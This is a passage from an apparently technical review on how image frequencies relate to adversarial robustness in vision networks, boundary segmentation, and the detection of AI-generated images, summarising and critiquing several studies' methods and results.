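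In these networks, robustness rose with the share of attack energy at 28 to 56 cycles per image, the range people use to recognise objects (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly). The correlation was 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cycles, −0.67 for 7 to 14 cycles and −0.81 for the top octave, so it doesn't change steadily from low to high frequencies. These correlations don't establish a cause. Guidance from later regions may change both the frequencies and the robustness, which would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

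Shao and colleagues then trained new networks without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the phases of all waves outside a chosen frequency band. This keeps the picture's power spectrum but makes the scrambled waves useless for recognition. They trained five networks for each condition and checked that attacks shifted towards the chosen band.

| Band left intact | Effect on robustness to attacks |
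|---|---|
| 28–56 cycles | Worse, and worse still with more scrambled pictures |
| Below 3.5 cycles | About the same or slightly better |
| Low frequencies, as defined by two kinds of Gaussian blur | About the same or slightly better |
| Both 28–56 cycles and below 3.5 cycles | Worse |

The low-frequency networks shifted much further towards low frequencies than the brain-guided ones but gained less robustness. If the shift were the main cause of the robustness gains, the low-frequency networks should have gained at least as much. Their internal features also came no closer, or only slightly closer, to brain responses.

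Scrambling only the 28–56 band reduced robustness, though less than scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency use is a by-product of learning more human-like features. They suspect that robustness depends on how cleanly a network separates the classes internally, which the experiment doesn't test. Scrambling training pictures is also only one way to impose a frequency preference. The experiment is still the most direct evidence against frequency reliance as the main cause of robustness.

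### Forty-eight versions of one network

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) asked whether any such preference predicts performance more broadly. Earlier comparisons often mixed network designs, so they used 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They measured low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass images divided by accuracy on clean images, averaged over four cutoffs, and high-frequency bias the same way with high-pass images. They then compared both biases with accuracy on four groups of tests.

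| | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or unusually hard photographs | Sketches, cartoons and restyled pictures | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency bias | No clear relation | No clear relation | No clear relation | Positive |
| High-frequency bias | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |

Where the top row shows no relation, this is partly because two groups of networks had opposite trends. Among the adversarially trained networks, a stronger low-frequency bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs. Among the other networks, it went with moderately better results on every group of images except ordinary photographs. So a low-frequency bias can go with better or worse robustness, depending on how the network acquired it.

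Accuracy rose as networks began to recognise a few high-pass pictures, then levelled off or fell, so the positive relations in the bottom row don't mean that networks should use as much fine detail as possible. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of high-pass pictures on average. Some of the benefit could come from frequency shortcuts, although Gavrikov and Keuper think it unlikely that so many different test sets share the same shortcuts.

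Shape bias and the width of the critical band also failed to predict generalisation across all four groups of networks. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains how well these networks generalise, though a combination might. They add that their adversarially trained networks had nearly identical settings, so the trends in that group may not hold for adversarial training in general.

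## Do high-frequency inputs help find object boundaries and AI-generated images?

Classifiers don't have to locate objects, so their scores test only indirectly whether high frequencies carry object outlines. Segmentation is a more direct test because the network must decide which side of a border each pixel is on. Researchers also use high frequencies to detect AI-generated images, but the useful signal there has little to do with outlines.

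### A high-frequency prompt for a frozen network

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Visual Prompting for Low-Level Structure Segmentations*, adapted one pretrained network to four tasks: marking camouflaged objects, doctored parts of photographs, shadows and out-of-focus areas. They froze the roughly 61 million encoder parameters of SegFormer, a segmentation transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only the decoder, which turns features into a mask, and a small add-on that feeds extra signals, called prompts, into every transformer layer.

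The add-on works in four steps:

1. A program takes the Fourier transform of the picture, sets the central part to zero and transforms back, which leaves a high-frequency picture.
2. A trainable layer turns each patch of that picture into a short list of numbers.
3. Another trainable layer does the same with SegFormer's own first features for the picture.
4. A small network adds the two lists, processes the sum and passes the result to a transformer layer as its prompt.

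They use high frequencies because they argue that pretraining on altered copies of pictures taught the network to ignore fine detail, which the four tasks need, rather than because high frequencies carry outlines.

The best version removed the central 25% of the Fourier plane. A square of that area extends to 0.25 cycles per pixel, the same cutoff as a one-level Haar split, or 80 cycles across the 320-pixel pictures in the out-of-focus task. Taken literally, the paper's formula describes a cross-shaped region that covers about 60% of the plane, and removing it would delete every wave that runs exactly across or down the picture, however fine. The stated 25% suggests that the code used the square.

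### What the high frequencies add to the prompt

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the network with other images in place of the high-frequency one. The camouflage score in the table measures how well the predicted mask matches the object. The forgery and focus scores combine the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of target pixels that the network marked. Higher is better for these three scores, but the shadow column gives an error rate, so lower is better there.

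| Version | Camouflage | Forgery | Shadow error | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only, no add-on | 0.783 | 0.396 | 4.36 | 0.891 |
| Add-on without a second picture | 0.844 | 0.619 | 1.61 | 0.926 |
| With an all-zero picture | 0.844 | 0.630 | 1.45 | 0.922 |
| With the original picture | 0.840 | 0.630 | 1.59 | 0.922 |
| With a blurred picture | 0.842 | 0.631 | 1.52 | 0.928 |
| With a noise-filtered picture | 0.843 | 0.637 | 1.47 | 0.923 |
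| With the high-frequency picture | 0.846 | 0.636 | 1.35 | 0.928 |

With 3.7 million trained parameters, the method beat retraining the entire network on three of the four tasks. But the add-on provides 91% to 97% of the improvement over training the decoder alone even without any high-frequency input.

An all-zero picture contains no information, so its layer can only add the same constant everywhere. Using it still came within 0.002 of using the high-frequency picture on camouflage and within 0.006 on forgery. The versions in the second and third rows receive the same information about the image but differ by 0.011 on forgery and 0.16 on shadows. Those differences are larger than the high-frequency picture's lead over the all-zero one, so the lead could be due to chance.

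The benefit also depends on the cutoff. Liu and colleagues tried five cutoffs, and only the 25% version beat the all-zero image on shadows or camouflage. They chose this cutoff using the same scores they report as their main result, so the comparison favours the high-frequency version.

In forgery detection, a noise filter from photo forensics did slightly better than the Fourier filter. This is plausible because a region pasted from another photograph often has different noise, which can reveal it even if it has no visible outline.

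### High frequencies inside a segmentation network

FGD2HF, a segmentation network by Yang and colleagues, takes its high frequencies from feature maps instead of pixels. It processes an image in four stages, each producing a feature map half as wide and half as high as the one before. For a 512-pixel picture, the first map is 128 positions wide, so a Haar transform splits it at around 32 cycles per picture, and the next two maps at around 16 and 8. These cutoffs apply to frequencies in the feature maps, not in the image itself.

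Attention and shrinking both weaken the differences between neighbouring positions, so Yang and colleagues pass the high-frequency bands of each stage to the next. They caution that these bands may contain "task-irrelevant noise". Their network therefore multiplies each high-frequency value by a gate between 0 and 2, which it calculates from the high-frequency values and the low-frequency features around them.

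The network then groups positions based on the two bands, and positions in the same group exchange information. The high-frequency branch is also trained to predict the true borders between classes, and this task makes up 20% of the loss.

The table gives results for a mid-sized version on the scene dataset ADE20K. Region overlap is the usual segmentation score. Boundary overlap is the same score computed only within a band along the borders, about 14 pixels wide for a 512-pixel image.

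| Version | Parameters (millions) | Region overlap | Boundary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 23.4 | 48.1% | 38.6% |
| Without both frequency modules | 18.1 | 44.3% | 34.2% |
| High frequencies suppressed | 23.4 | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Gate without low-frequency features | 23.2 | 47.5% | 37.2% |

Removing both modules lowers boundary overlap by 4.4 points but also removes more than a fifth of the parameters. Suppressing only the high frequencies leaves the parameter count unchanged and lowers overlap by 2.1 points at boundaries and 0.9 points over whole regions. High frequencies therefore account for about half of the modules' boundary gain and a quarter of their region gain.

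Part of the 2.1 points may come from extra supervision rather than the high-frequency inputs. The border-prediction task trains the same high-frequency branch, and no version removes only that task.

Removing low frequencies from the gate also lowers boundary overlap by 1.4 points, two thirds of the drop caused by suppressing high frequencies altogether. This fits Marr and Hildreth's 1980 argument that a program needs several scales to tell a real border from surface detail.

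In another control, on the everyday-object dataset SBD, Yang and colleagues replaced the frequency bands with a shrunken copy of the same earlier features. Boundary overlap fell from 77.9% to 73.6%. A Haar transform keeps all the information in a feature map, whereas shrinking usually loses some. The drop may therefore come from lost detail rather than from no longer separating the frequencies. Passing on every value without a transform would distinguish the two explanations.

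The boundary gains also look smaller when FGD2HF is compared with other networks. SegMAN-S, a slightly larger network that doesn't process frequencies separately, reached 37.4% boundary overlap on ADE20K, 1.2 points below FGD2HF. SFFNet, which uses frequency features, reached 35.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that frequency information doesn't necessarily give better boundaries, and they also credit the rest of their network. On SBD, removing one attention block from their encoder lowered region overlap by 3.3 points, while replacing the frequency bands lowered it by 1.7.

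### Why image generators leave traces

An image generator usually starts from a small grid of features and enlarges it step by step. One way to double a row's length is to put a zero after every value. A flat row of 2, 2, 2, 2 then becomes 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, which is a constant 1 plus a ripple at the Nyquist limit that alternates between +1 and −1. If later layers don't smooth the ripple away completely, a faint regular pattern remains. Copying each value instead avoids the zeros but makes neighbouring pixels too similar.

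Training does little to correct such errors. In their survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that subtle noise hardly affects how a picture looks, so optimisation often overlooks it. The noise is fairly even across real photographs, while in generated images its strength tends to follow the texture. The squared pixel error also gives little weight to high frequencies, which fits the shortage of fine detail that Degeorge and colleagues found in their generator's pictures.

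Other generators produce too much power at high frequencies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, compared the power spectra of real and generated images and found no consistent excess or deficit across the high band. They did find a consistent difference at its very end. In photographs, power keeps falling up to the highest frequency. In generated images it falls, reaches a minimum and then rises again. They call this spectral tail uplift and measure it as

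$$\Delta=\log_{10}S(1)-\min_{\rho\ge\rho_0}\log_{10}S(\rho)$$

Here $S(\rho)$ is the power at frequency $\rho$, averaged over all directions. Frequency is scaled so that the spectrum ends at 1, and the tail starts at $\rho_0$. A spectrum that only falls has $\Delta=0$.

The rise appeared in three families of generators: diffusion models, which remove noise step by step; autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece; and generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design that trains a generator against a network trained to detect its fakes. It also appeared when an autoencoder only compressed and rebuilt a real photograph.

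### Where the rise comes from

Li and colleagues attribute the rise to activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. A convolution can strengthen or weaken the waves in its input but can't create new ones, whereas a nonlinear step such as squaring can. They prove that a polynomial activation of degree $d$ raises the highest frequency in a signal from $M$ to $dM$, with the coefficient

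$$\widehat{\phi(x)}_{dM}=a_d\,(\hat x_M)^d$$

where $\hat x_M$ is the strength of the original top wave and $a_d$ the polynomial's leading coefficient. Over $L$ layers the top frequency can grow by a factor of $d^L$, provided that the convolutions in between let the new waves through.

This explains how new frequencies arise but not why they collect at the end of the spectrum. The proof treats the signal as a continuous curve, which has no upper limit on frequency. In a row of 64 values the limit is 32 cycles, so squaring a 20-cycle wave produces a 40-cycle wave that shows up as a 24-cycle wave.

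The experiments provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues passed photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and measured an uplift of 0.14, which means that power at the end of the spectrum was about 38% above its minimum. Removing the activation functions reduced the uplift to 0.00. The same network with random weights gave an uplift of 0.06. Eight other autoencoders gave similar results. However, removing the activations also stops a trained network from rebuilding pictures properly, so it affects much more than the tail.

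### Teaching a detector about the tail

Li and colleagues trained a detector on photographs and reconstructions of them. The main network, a large version of DINOv3, takes only the image as input. During training, a second network processes the image's spectrum, and one of its modules receives only the part from $\rho=0.7$ to 1. An extra loss pushes the main network's features towards the second network's. The weight of this loss drops to zero before training is half over, and the finished detector doesn't use the second network.

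The detector had a balanced accuracy of 97.0% across nine benchmarks, most of which used generators it had not seen in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on real and generated images. The same transformer without the frequency training scored 94.2%. The module for the tail added 1.9 points on its own, and the network for the whole spectrum added 0.2.

The location of the band matters most. The gain over the image-only detector was 0.3 points with the range from 0.6 to 0.9 and 2.1 points with the much narrower range from 0.9 to 1. If 1 is the Nyquist limit, the narrower range begins at 0.45 cycles per pixel, well above the frequencies people use to recognise objects.

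This signal depends on how an image was made, not on what it shows. The tail module receives power averaged over all directions, without the phases that determine where edges lie, so it gets no outlines. The real and generated training images also show the same scenes. Cai and Li's explanation for their extra channel, that high frequencies describe the object, therefore doesn't apply to this detector, although both methods use high frequencies to flag unusual images.

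The gain is uneven across the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without frequency training | With frequency training |
|---|---|---|
| ForenSynths (13 GANs) | 83.8% | 94.7% |
| AIGCDetectionBenchmark (7 GANs, 10 diffusion models) | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| SynthWildx (3 diffusion models, images from the web) | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| WildRF (unknown generators) | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| GenImage (1 GAN, 7 diffusion models) | 97.4% | 98.6% |
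| DRCT-2M (13 diffusion models) | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Chameleon (unknown generators) | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Synthbuster (9 diffusion models) | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| EvalGEN (3 diffusion, 2 autoregressive models) | 99.3% | 98.9% |

About half of the total improvement is on ForenSynths, and much of the rest is also on GAN images. Scores on many diffusion benchmarks were already close to 100%. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8 points, but the nine scores in the table rise from an average of 94.8% to 97.1%, a gain of 2.3 points. The choice of transformer made a bigger difference. Without frequency training, replacing the older DINOv2 with the large DINOv3 model raised average accuracy from 90.0% to 94.2%.

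### Disturbing the finest detail

A second approach needs no examples of generated images. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, add faint high-frequency noise to a picture and measure how much its internal features change. For a picture $x$, noise $\delta$ and an encoder $f$, the score is the cosine similarity

$$S(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

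Sonoda and Srinivasan make the noise by taking random values, removing the lower frequencies with a Fourier transform and adding the result separately to each 14-pixel patch. They take the features from a middle layer of CLIP, because its last layer is trained to capture meaning and tends to ignore small changes in detail. A high score means that the noise hardly changed the features, and the method classifies the picture as generated. They reason that real photographs contain more varied fine detail, so high-frequency noise changes their features more.

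They measured AUROC on three benchmarks and compared their method with eight others that also need no training.

| Benchmark | Generators | Sonoda and Srinivasan | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFake | 34 | 0.881 | 0.779 |
| Semi-Truth | 5 | 0.841 | 0.779 |
| GenImage | 8 | 0.972 | 0.956 |

On OpenFake, the score ranged from 0.700 for images from Grok 2 to 0.973 for a variant of Stable Diffusion XL. The method took about 7 milliseconds per image on one processor, less than a third of the time the next fastest method took. The default layer is the one that worked best on OpenFake, so the average score for that benchmark is probably somewhat too high.

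The explanation for these scores is less certain than the scores themselves. RIGID, an earlier detector, also adds noise and compares features, but uses the encoder DINOv2. Xu and colleagues report that it relies on the opposite pattern, in which real photographs shift less than generated ones. That pattern is also plausible, since an encoder trained on real photographs should produce more stable features for them. In Sonoda and Srinivasan's tests, RIGID scored 0.760 on GenImage, 0.536 on OpenFake and 0.418 on Semi-Truth, where its ranking was inverted.

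Sonoda and Srinivasan's own method also depends on the encoder. Its performance fell to 0.680 with DINOv2 and to 0.502 (no better than chance) with a small DINOv3 model, even though they picked the best layer for each. The score it gives a picture therefore depends on how the encoder was trained as well as how the picture was made. The method only ranks pictures, and they leave the choice of a threshold for labelling a picture as generated to future work.

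### Edited files and newer generators

Ordinary image processing changes the frequencies these detectors rely on. Compression and blur remove fine detail, and resizing shifts it to other frequencies or deletes it. Xu and colleagues report that all three generally reduce accuracy, and that heavier processing reduces it further. Training on compressed copies doesn't always prevent this. Li and colleagues' detector lost only a few points in such tests, perhaps because the finished version doesn't use the spectrum directly. Sonoda and Srinivasan's scores declined noticeably under noise and compression.

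Processing can also make a detector look better than it is. Xu and colleagues describe DIRE, a detector that seemed robust until later work traced much of its success to file formats. The generated images in its data were PNG files and the real ones were JPEGs, so it had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression. Differences in image size can mislead a detector in the same way. Training on photographs and their reconstructions, as Li and colleagues did, reduces such differences, though a photograph that was once a JPEG keeps traces of that compression.

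Detectors can also fail on images from newer generators, a problem that isn't limited to frequency methods. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five general image classifiers to tell human artwork from the output of older diffusion models, and tested them on 10,000 pictures in ten art styles from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The classifiers labelled many of these pictures as human work, but seldom labelled human art as AI output. The classifier built on CLIP did best.
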